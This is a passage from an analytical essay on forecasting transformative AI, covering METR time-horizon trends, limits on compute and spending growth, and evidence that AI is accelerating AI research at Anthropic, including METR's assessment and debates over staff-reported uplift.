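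A longer horizon doesn't necessarily mean that fewer engineers are needed. Even if the horizon doubles and the AI needs help half as often, each remaining failure may be harder to understand and take longer to fix. Some work is also worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen than for software tasks, so forecasters can't simply apply the coding trend to AI that matches experts at almost everything.

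METR's equation assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian refitted the data without this assumption and got better predictions for tasks left out of the fit. In their version, tasks that take a person 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Increasing the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore a much smaller achievement than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the measured horizon has grown exponentially.

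They also see no reason why the nearly straight relationship elsewhere should continue for longer tasks. Even if AI keeps improving at the same pace, the horizon will leap if hundred-hour tasks turn out to be hardly harder than thirty-hour ones, and stall if they are much harder.

### Benchmark tasks and real work

In November 2026, the writer Ramez Naam compared benchmark horizons with figures from inside AI companies in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. At an 80% chance of success, he found that benchmark horizons were 33 times those on real work at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google when he matched the AIs being compared. For the best AI on 1 September, he estimated a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply real-work horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

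OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) can be used to test the first of these. The company estimated how often its coding agents finish research tasks without human help, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the rates for two bands of task length. Plotting each rate at the middle of its band on a logarithmic scale and fitting a logistic curve through the two points gives a rough horizon for each month.

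| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% horizon of 16 minutes is close to Naam's 12, so his figure for OpenAI is about right. His claim that real-work horizons grow far more slowly than the benchmark trend also holds at 80%, where the horizon grew only about 30% in seven months. It does not hold at 50%, where the horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's. These estimates come from two points, and the 80% horizons are well below the shortest tasks in the table, but the results suggest that much of the disagreement is about reliability.

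Tasks that can't be finished at all shorten an AI's measured horizon, especially at high success rates. An agent may lack access to a system, or the instructions may leave out something that only a colleague knows. If 15% of OpenAI's tasks were like this, the October figures would imply an 80% horizon of 34 minutes on the rest, twice as long as the horizon on all the tasks. METR's benchmark would have the same problem at higher success rates. If 2% of its tasks were broken, every AI would have a 99% horizon of zero. Naam discusses this objection and two others: that Epoch's index, which he used to estimate the benchmark horizons, may not be the ideal measure, and that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies he studied.

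METR had also said from the start that its tasks are cleaner than real work and that AI does worse on messy tasks. A forecast can still be useful if the gap between performance on METR's tasks and on real work stays the same size. A constant factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at four months per doubling it would delay a real-work milestone by about 20 months. A widening gap would delay it much more, and at 80% reliability the gap at OpenAI seems to be widening.

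Other tests on real work support Naam's general point. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) of Epoch AI tried six models on the organisation's own tasks and found that none met its standard for employees, not even the two at the top of its capabilities index. An AC has to replace engineers in their actual work, so anyone who uses METR's horizon to forecast one should either set the threshold well above the length of an engineer's longest projects or lower the horizon to allow for the gap.

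Neither adjustment applies to forecasts based on uplift, because AI can make people faster while still failing often on its own. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs its models for users. An engineer can hand over the monitoring and keep writing the code. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. In the same month as that estimate, METR's staff rejected every evaluation an AI had designed. Dividing work between engineers and AI helps explain how both could happen.

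## What happens when growth in compute slows

Even a perfectly measured trend may not continue if the conditions behind it change. AI improved quickly in the early 2020s while companies were rapidly increasing their computing power (compute), spending and staff. None of these can keep growing at recent rates for long.

### Chips, money, power and people

In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it had grown roughly sixfold. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI says the signs of this are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between two generations of chips.

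The leading AI companies have grown faster than the chip supply by taking a larger share of it. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15–20% of the total at the end of that year. If they start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples, they will have about 80% of the total after five years, and from then on they can grow only as fast as the supply.

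Spending also limits how fast compute can grow. Epoch AI expected investment in AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. A dollar buys about 30% more computing power each year, so quadrupling compute each year requires roughly tripling spending. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach $29 trillion in 2030, about a quarter of what the world now produces. Epoch AI concludes that such growth is feasible only if AI starts to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

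The largest cloud companies are close to spending all the cash they earn. The Decoder reports Epoch AI's finding that investment by five of them was growing about 70% a year and their operating cash flow only 23%, so investment would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. At the same rates, investment would be 2.6 times cash flow three years later. Companies can cover the difference by borrowing or selling shares, and Alphabet recently raised $85 billion in equity. But analysts do not expect the growth to last. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows investment by the big cloud companies rising from $416 billion in 2025 to $777 billion in 2026 and about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then staying almost flat until 2030.

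For now, AI companies can still raise the money for more compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concluded that, for Anthropic, financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If its spending kept quadrupling each year, it would rise from about $40 billion a year to $2.6 trillion in three years, more than twice what analysts expect all the big cloud companies to invest in 2029.

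Projections of electricity use give similar numbers. OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. If that capacity tripled every year until the end of 2030, it would reach about 460 gigawatts, roughly the average electricity use of the United States today. OpenAI plans for slower growth, with a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. Powering a single site is less of a problem. Epoch AI projected that on past trends the largest AI supercomputer in 2030 would need 9 gigawatts, which is huge but not absurd.

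There is less evidence about how fast staff will grow. Kwa's small model has staff doubling every year until 2029 and then growing by 10% a year. These figures are guesses, but staff growth has to slow at some point. A company with 3,000 researchers that doubled its staff every year would have 96,000 after five years, and it takes years to train a good researcher.

### How long a hundredfold increase takes

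Kwa also assumes that growth in compute slows gradually. Compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and doubles in 2030. After that, according to METR's description of the model, the yearly growth factor falls linearly to 1.25 in 2058. Kwa chose the later figures to approximate those in the AI Futures Model, so both models include a similar slowdown.

If compute grows by a constant factor *g* each year, a hundredfold increase takes ln 100 / ln *g* years. The next table also includes a case in which spending stops growing, but chips still improve by 30% a year and companies keep their old chips running.

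| Growth of compute | Years for a hundredfold increase |
|---|---|
| 6x a year, as for new chips in 2023 | 2.6 |
| 2.6x a year, Kwa's rate until 2029 | 4.8 |
| Kwa's falling rate, from the start of 2030 | 7.1 |
| Flat spending after growth of 2.5x a year | 14 |
| 1.25x a year, Kwa's rate in 2058 | 20.6 |

Compute keeps growing after spending levels off, because each year's new chips add to the stock. In the flat-spending case, it grows 1.8-fold in the first year, 1.6-fold in the second and 1.4-fold in the fourth.

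The slowdown in Kwa's model is milder. Compute still grows almost 1.9-fold in 2035, which would require spending to rise by about 40% that year unless the leading company took a larger share of the world's chips. If investment levels off in 2027, as the analysts expect, the model overestimates compute in the 2030s.

Slower growth in compute also slows software progress, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If AI gave researchers no help, software efficiency in Kwa's model would settle at this growth rate:

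*g*(software) = [α · *g*(staff) + ζ · *g*(compute)] / β

Each *g* is the natural logarithm of a yearly growth factor. As before, α and ζ are the returns to labour and compute, and β is the rising difficulty of research. With values in the middle of Kwa's ranges (α = 0.21, ζ = 0.69, β = 0.65), software efficiency grows about 3.4-fold a year if staff and compute grow at the rates of the 2020s, and about 2.1-fold at the rates of 2030. Slower staff growth accounts for about two fifths of the drop, and slower compute growth for the rest.

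Growth in effective compute, which combines hardware and software, therefore slows from about 9x a year to 4.3x. A hundredfold increase then takes 3.2 years instead of 2.1.

### An early peak and a long tail

A slowdown stretches out the late part of a forecast without changing the early part. Suppose effective compute grows tenfold a year until the end of 2029, fourfold a year from 2030 to 2034 and twofold a year after that. These rates are invented, but they fall roughly between the rates in Kwa's slowdown and those under flat spending. The date of a milestone then depends on how much effective compute it needs.

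| Effective compute needed | Date if tenfold growth continues | Date with the slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times today's | End of 2029 | End of 2029 |
| 1 million times today's | End of 2032 | End of 2034 |
| 1 billion times today's | End of 2035 | End of 2044 |

Each row's requirement is a thousand times the previous row's. Each increase adds three years if growth is steady, but with the slowdown the first adds five years and the second adds ten.

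Suppose a forecaster doesn't know which requirement is right, and gives an 8% chance to each of the next ten factors of ten and 20% to anything beyond them. The chance of arrival in a given year is then 8% times the number of factors of ten by which effective compute grows that year. This is 8% a year through 2029, 4.8% a year from 2030 to 2034 and 2.4% a year from 2035.

Without the slowdown, all ten years from 2027 to 2036 would be equally likely. With it, the most likely years are 2027 to 2029, although the forecaster has no particular reason to think the milestone is close. The median date moves from April 2033 to October 2035, and the date by which the milestone has an 80% chance of arriving moves from the end of 2036 to April 2048.

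The hazard rate follows the same pattern. It rises from 8% in 2027 to 9.5% in 2029, as the forecaster rules out the easier requirements. It then drops to 6.3% in 2030 and 4.6% in 2035. So if the milestone has not arrived by 2030, the forecaster should expect a longer wait than before, even though AI will be much more capable by then.

Kokotajlo's January 2026 forecast has the same general shape, with a peak in 2028 and more than 10% of its probability after 2050. Uncertainty about growth rates can also produce a long tail without a slowdown, as in the lognormal. But the slowdown explains why the peak should fall in the late 2020s, and why forecasters who agree about the next two years can differ by decades on where they place the last 10% of their probability.

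### "By 2030 or much later"

In 2025, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, applied this reasoning to AGI. He argued that recent progress came from rapid growth in computing power and the research workforce, which can continue until around 2030 before running into limits on money, electricity, chips and people. He concluded that either AI will become powerful enough by about 2030 to pay for its own growth or speed up its own development, or progress will slow and AGI may take much longer. Dwarkesh Patel expected the yearly chance of AGI to fall sharply after 2030 for the same reason.

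The figures from 2026 support Todd's timing. To sustain growth in compute, investment would have to reach an implausible share of the world economy by about 2030. Around the same time, the leading companies might no longer be able to increase their share of the world's chips.

They give less support to "much later". Epoch AI sees no reason to expect progress to stop in 2029, since chips will keep improving and companies can go on training new models on the computing power they have. The length of the delay depends on how far short AI still is. If AI needs only ten times more effective compute at the end of 2029, fourfold annual growth instead of tenfold adds eight months. With the invented growth rates used above, the delay reaches a decade only if AI still needs about three million times more effective compute at that point.

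The argument also assumes that capabilities depend closely on growth in compute, which the record since 2023 gives reason to doubt. Growth in new chip capacity fell from sixfold to 2.5-fold a year in 2024, yet Epoch AI's capabilities index began to rise almost twice as fast that April. This may be partly because companies needed time to install the chips from the 2023 surge and train models on them. OpenAI's own compute also kept growing fourfold a year. But the growing use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error on tasks with a score, may also have contributed.

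A new kind of training can grow very fast for a while because it starts small. If reinforcement learning uses 1% of a model's training compute, a company can multiply it fifty times and it will still use only about half as much compute as the rest of training. Once the new kind makes up a large part of the total, it can grow only as fast as the total. Each new method therefore postpones the slowdown for a few years. Kwa lists four things companies have scaled up so far: training on text, learning from human feedback, reinforcement learning for agents, and the computing power a model uses while answering. Kwa thinks one or two more could keep progress going after 2030. No one can know in advance whether researchers will find them, so the possibility justifies putting more probability on the early 2030s but not assuming that the trend will continue.

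Progress in pretraining, the oldest of these methods, has also sped up. OpenAI published how well 13 of its models since GPT-3.5 predict a fixed set of text from the company's codebase, measured before any reinforcement learning. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the models' prediction error had fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than from 2022 to early 2026. The supply of chips didn't start growing seven times faster in February, but a jump to a much larger training run could explain the change, as could better algorithms. The new trend also covers less than a year.

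### How much of the progress comes from algorithms

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high, which suggests that algorithms matter more than outsiders thought. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish added that progress could speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even without much larger training runs, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

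"Most" allows for exceptions, and a reply in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more. Anthropic also has the unusual view that it is more efficient than its competitors, so its figures may not apply to the whole industry.

Still, 10²⁶ operations is a small part of what a leading AI company's chips can do in a year. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had computing power equivalent to a million or more of Nvidia's H100 chips at the end of 2025. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and if it averages 40% of that in practice, a million of them need about three days for 10²⁶ operations. In principle, Anthropic could have used those chips to train a model with a hundred times as much compute in ten months. That would have left nothing for customers or experiments, but chip supply doesn't directly determine the size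 of a training run, so training runs could keep growing for some time after growth in the chip supply slows.

Forecasters who anchor on compute usually compare the training compute of past models with what those models could do, then extrapolate to the compute a milestone would need. If outsiders overestimated every model's compute by the same factor, the ratio between the compute of today's models and the compute needed for the milestone would not change. If they overestimated recent models by more than older ones, they credited hardware with gains that came from software, and would predict too sharp a slowdown when hardware growth slows.

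Ho and colleagues had already estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, slightly faster than the initial fivefold rate in Kwa's model. At that rate, software supplied about 65% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale if training compute grew 2.6-fold a year over the same period, and 56% if it grew fourfold. Kaplan's word "dominated" suggests a share at least that large.

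But progress in algorithms still depends on compute. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which fits the formula above, where slower compute growth eventually slows software too. Some improvements also work only in large models. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical technique that makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. If training runs stopped growing, companies would get no more of these gains. Davidson expects the effect to be small, because companies probably measure algorithmic progress every few months, and training runs don't grow much in that time.

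AI that does research could make up for slower growth in staff and compute, but it needs compute too. METR attributes 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share is below half, because more productive researchers give a company a reason to buy more compute for experiments, which also speeds up research. In the model Tadepalli uses, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling both doubles progress, but doubling labour alone raises it only 1.46-fold. With fixed compute, a company would need 3.5 times as much labour to double its progress.

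Better chips for running AI loosen this limit somewhat. According to Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while raw computing power grew only 2.6-fold. But researchers have to share that capacity with customers, and *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for AI output seems to be growing much faster than supply. A company that wants to run millions of AI researchers may have to turn away paying customers.

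## When AI speeds up AI research

Almost all the data behind these forecasts come from years when people did the AI research. Once AI does a large share of that research, its progress affects how fast it improves, so a trend fitted to earlier years may no longer hold. By the autumn of 2026, there was evidence that this feedback had begun at Anthropic.

### The feedback condition

Suppose AI does all the research at a company, and the company buys no more chips. If its software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But each improvement is harder to find than the last, so progress speeds up only if each doubling of research effort yields more than one doubling of software efficiency.

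If the number of doublings, *r*, is above 1, the extra researchers more than make up for the rising difficulty, and each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before. Writers on AI call this a software-only singularity, or more loosely an intelligence explosion. If *r* is below 1, the extra researchers still help, but progress slows.

The next table shows an imaginary company whose software efficiency doubles in the first three months after AI takes over its research. Superintelligence is twelve doublings away. At any level of efficiency, twice the effort makes the software improve twice as fast.

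| *r* | Each doubling takes | Time for twelve doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 21% less time than the last | 14 months |
| 1 | the same time | 3 years |
| 0.7 | 35% more time than the last | 25 years |

Real companies keep buying chips, so 25 years is too long. But the table shows why a date for the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) implies very little about the date of superintelligence unless the forecaster also has a view on *r*.

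Kwa's small model gives a rough idea of its value. With inputs from the middle of Kwa's ranges, doubling research labour alone eventually yields 0.21/0.65 ≈ 0.3 doublings of software efficiency, well short of the condition. Doubling both labour and computing power yields (0.21 + 0.69)/0.65 ≈ 1.4 doublings, which meets it. So the answer depends on whether better researchers can replace additional chips, for example by choosing experiments so well that they need to run fewer.

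Data from before 2025 aren't enough to answer that, partly because companies increased staff and computing power at the same time. Suppose both had doubled every year. Kwa's model would then produce exactly the same history if its two exponents were swapped, with 0.69 for labour and 0.21 for computing power. But doubling labour alone would yield 1.06 doublings instead of 0.3, so the swapped version predicts an explosion and the original a slowdown.

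The other difficulty is that research effort in those years grew because companies hired people, not because their software had improved. Most of the loop didn't exist yet, so nobody could observe it.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR has since examined the loop more closely than any other outsider. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was published on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

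METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the figure were near 1.3x or 3x. It also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports that the best scores rose by about 15 points a year until October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

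Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give figures from 1.1x to 2.9x. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4x. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. Anthropic's benchmarks are also running out of questions that its best models can't answer, which makes recent scores harder to interpret.

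A forecaster also needs to know whether the index jumped once or is still rising faster, because only a lasting acceleration would keep bringing milestones closer. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump when Mythos arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, also fits well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could support a single jump, but points out that Anthropic's unreleased models rule it out. Adding the newest ones raised the estimate from about 1.7x to 1.9x. Both accounts include a lasting acceleration and differ mainly on its size.

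There is less public evidence about the cause. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and thinks factors besides AI probably contributed in late 2025. Its 80% figure is a guess about October 2026.

The interviews show how AI could have such an effect. One researcher used to need a day or two to code and run some ideas, and now tries more of them because AI does that part. Others hand ten ideas to AI agents at once. But METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers told METR they saw "signs of life" there.

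Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report. METR states that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers speed up. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely. It acknowledges that much of the removed evidence has several plausible interpretations, so even the full report might not settle the matter.

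Readers can therefore check the benchmark trend but have to rely on METR for the 80%. METR disclosed some facts that help readers decide how far to trust it. One member of the team had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also admits that it could lose access to companies if it criticises redactions.

Anthropic's private estimate was close to METR's. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)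 found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The closeness of the two estimates makes a misreading by METR less likely, but it isn't independent confirmation, because both use Anthropic's data.

### A speed-up the model had almost ruled out

Five days after METR's report, Lifland and colleagues combined its two main findings to estimate that AI alone was making Anthropic's models improve 1.7 times as fast as they used to. Simple arithmetic gives the same answer, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, and adding that to the original rate of 1 gives about 1.7.

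Both findings are uncertain, so that number is too. The next table shows the same calculation for METR's other results, and for the possibility that AI caused only half of the acceleration.

| METR's analysis | Overall speed-up | Due to AI, if its share is 80% | Due to AI, if its share is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest alternative | 1.1x | 1.08x | 1.05x |
| All developers | 1.4x | 1.32x | 1.2x |
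| Main estimate | 1.9x | 1.72x | 1.45x |
| Highest alternative | 2.9x | 2.52x | 1.95x |

In August, Kokotajlo's distribution, the most aggressive of the project's model-based ones, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7x or more in November. Other forecasters had also expected less, including Greenblatt, who according to Mowshowitz had predicted 1.15x to 1.3x for the year.

The figure is apparently ahead of *AI 2027*, even though Lifland and Kokotajlo estimate that measurable progress overall was at about 75% of the scenario's pace. When the team used its model to reproduce the scenario, AI's contribution to research reached 1.7x around April 2027, five months later than METR's findings imply.

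The authors could have discarded the model or changed its inputs by hand. Instead they kept it as it was in August, with the same ranges for every input, and filtered its results:

1. Draw a value for every input at random and run the model.
2. Record how much AI is speeding up progress in that run in November 2026.
3. Discard the run unless the speed-up matches the 1.7x inferred from METR's report.
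4. Repeat many times, and read the distribution of SAR dates from the runs that remain.

This is a form of Bayesian updating. The surviving runs mostly have input values that tend to produce a 1.7x speed-up.

The surviving runs have a median SAR date of February 2027, only three months after the forecast. Adding the requirement of a 1.2x speed-up in May 2026 made the dates later. Under both conditions, the extra speed grew from 0.2 to 0.7 in six months, doubling about every 3.3 months. In runs filtered only on the November figure, it had typically grown faster.

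They compared the filtered model with several simpler methods.

| Method | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, filtered for 1.7x in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extrapolating AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolating the rise in software research uplift per point of the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extrapolating how much of Anthropic's research AI has automated | late 2027 |
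| Tom Davidson's toy model | some time in 2027 |
| Extrapolating the uplift that staff report | mid-2028 |

The method based on the capabilities index gives a date of December if the staff's reports of their uplift are accurate, and July if AI did no meaningful research a year ago, because the whole speed-up must then have happened in the past year. Davidson's model assumes a software-only singularity, so it can't be evidence that one will happen.

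Most of the simple extrapolations leave out any further speed-up from automation, which could make their dates too late. But people may overstate their own uplift, which would make the last date too early. The methods also share much of their evidence, as several extrapolate about a year of data from Anthropic. If that year was unusual, they will all be wrong in the same direction.

In August, Kokotajlo had given SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Now all the authors thought SAR would probably arrive during 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown, and they gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. METR's report was the largest reason for the change. The authors published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and they warned that the modelling might contain errors, though probably not ones that would undermine the main conclusions.

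### What a filtered model can support

If fewer than 4% of runs reach 1.7x, a filter that keeps every run at or above that level will keep fewer than 400 out of 10,000. A narrower filter will keep even fewer. Running the model more times would increase the number kept, but they would still be the same unusual kind of run, with several inputs far from their expected values at once.

Which inputs move depends on how uncertain they were to begin with. Suppose the speed-up is the sum of two independent inputs, each with a bell-curve distribution. When the total turns out higher than expected, the best estimate of each input rises by:

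shift in input *i* = (σ*ᵢ*² / sum of both σ²) × surprise in the total

Here σ*ᵢ* is the standard deviation of input *i*. Suppose one input is AI's help with coding, which people have measured a little, and the other is AI's research taste, which they have hardly measured. If the standard deviation for taste is three times as large, the filter assigns nine tenths of the surprise to taste and one tenth to coding. Its estimate of AI's taste would then rise a lot, although none of the new evidence is about taste.

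The conclusion matters because a SAR is an Automated Coder with excellent research taste, so overestimating the taste of today's AI makes the SAR's forecast date much earlier. Something similar happened in the real model. Lifland and colleagues explain that the filtered model gives an earlier date than the simple taste extrapolation partly because its runs usually start with better taste. In the median run, AI already matched a median researcher in September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding in November that its staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, though designing evaluations is only one kind of research.

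A filter also can't select an explanation that the model doesn't contain. Suppose a forecaster starts out 90% confident in a model that gives the observed speed-up a 4% chance, and puts the other 10% on some missing cause that would give it a 30% chance. The two products are 0.9 × 4% = 3.6% and 0.1 × 30% = 3%, so seeing the speed-up should raise the forecaster's probability that the model is missing something from 10% to about 45% (3 / 6.6). The filtered forecast leaves out that possibility.

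The 1.7x may also be wrong. Suppose a forecaster expected a speed-up of 1.25x, with a 4% chance of 1.7x or more, and treats METR's 1.3x to 3x as an 80% interval. On a logarithmic scale, METR's estimate is then almost twice as uncertain as the forecaster's expectation, and weighting the two by their uncertainty gives about 1.34x. This may discount METR's estimate too heavily, since METR's staff had their own expectations and may already have allowed for them. But a forecaster who filters for exactly 1.7x gives earlier expectations of the speed-up no weight.

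The authors tested different inputs and changes to the model's structure to find what had gone wrong. They called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusions. Until they know why the August model missed the speed-up, February 2027 is better read as one consequence of that model than as a measured date. The simple taste extrapolation needs fewer assumptions, and its dates of July and September still support the claim that SAR could well arrive in 2027.

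### How much of the speed-up came from AI

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

Hardware supplies part of the growth in effective compute, so software has to improve more than twice as fast for total growth to double. If software normally supplies 56% to 65% of the growth, as in the estimates above, it must improve about 2.5 to 2.8 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of the software speed-up, or 4x to 9x. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour speed-up must keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra estimates that the required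 labour speed-up is currently about 10x, with a wide margin either way.

This means doing everything ten times as fast, not having ten times as many researchers. The strictest reading of Anthropic's 4x is also about speed. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of about 12x in October, which Cotra thought agreed surprisingly well.

Tadepalli at first accepted this reasoning but later rejected it, pointing out that the 12x comes from informal polls in which staff clicked emoji in a chat program, and that METR itself treated the polls as very loose evidence. People who say "12x" might also be unwilling to say they were 1,100% more productive.

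Tadepalli then asks what a company would give up to keep its AI. The answer follows from the formula for software progress given earlier, which Tadepalli took from Greenblatt. If AI multiplies labour by *u*, a company that would accept losing all but a fraction *c* of its experimental compute to keep it satisfies:

*u*^0.55 × *c*^0.45 = 1

Even with *u* = 7, which Tadepalli had earlier found was enough for an overall speed-up of about 1.6x, *c* is only 0.09. Anthropic should then prefer losing 91% of its experimental compute to losing its AI. It should also prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its AI, because having researchers work seven times as fast is worth roughly as much as having 49 times as many of them. Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree with either statement.

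OpenAI asked its own staff a similar question. According to Tadepalli, the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute, or 40% of its people, to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2. Setting *c* to 0.7 gives an uplift of about 1.3x, and the answer about people gives nearly the same figure. An uplift of that size would speed up overall progress by only 10% to 12%.

OpenAI asked about the gain over an older model, not over working without AI, so the comparison is less damaging than it looks. If, hypothetically, GPT-5.2 already made researchers 1.5 times as fast, the total speedup would be about 2x. Anthropic may also use AI more effectively, but the difference between the companies would have to be very large to turn 2x into 10x. Tadepalli expects the true uplift to be higher than OpenAI's survey implies, but not as high as 10x.

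Other evidence suggests caution about the highest self-reports. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and framing, and judged that it provided little evidence about risk. Anthropic's engineers each contributed about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but the company's *When AI builds itself* calls this increase "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

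Experiments can avoid the problem of self-reports. In a pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a script for training a model run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant to use Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8x. If Opus 4.6 had already doubled people's speed, as Anthropic's staff reported in February, Fable 5 would raise the total to 3.6x. A 1.8x gain is large for models released a few months apart, but a total of 3.6x is still far from 12x. The task also suited AI, which does best on work with easily measured results, such as how long a script takes to run.

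Tadepalli's other main objection is that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in the compute that researchers use for experiments. In Greenblatt's model, doubling experimental compute relative to its trend speeds up overall progress by 1.24x without help from AI. This is why Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half. With METR's main estimate, that would make AI's contribution less than 1.45x.

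If Anthropic bought more compute because of AI, AI can fairly be credited with the extra spending, but a forecaster still has to treat the acceleration that came from compute separately from the rest. A company can't keep doubling its experimental compute relative to trend once chips and money run short, whereas AI can keep improving at low cost. The more of the acceleration came from compute, the less of it will continue by itself.

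Tadepalli also mentions Google DeepMind. Its public models caught up with the leaders in the autumn, although its reported research automation looks more like OpenAI's than Anthropic's. If AI's help with research now decided which company leads, DeepMind should have fallen further behind. Tadepalli concedes that DeepMind may still be behind in unreleased models. The example is also weak because a company can catch up in other ways, such as training on more compute.

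The public evidence supports an acceleration at Anthropic more strongly than it supports 80% as AI's share. Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that the hidden evidence is stronger than the public evidence. METR's staff have seen the hidden evidence, and it may be stronger. But a forecaster who can't see it should spread some probability over the lower rows and the right-hand column of the table above, instead of starting from 1.7x alone.

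### From AI research to everything else

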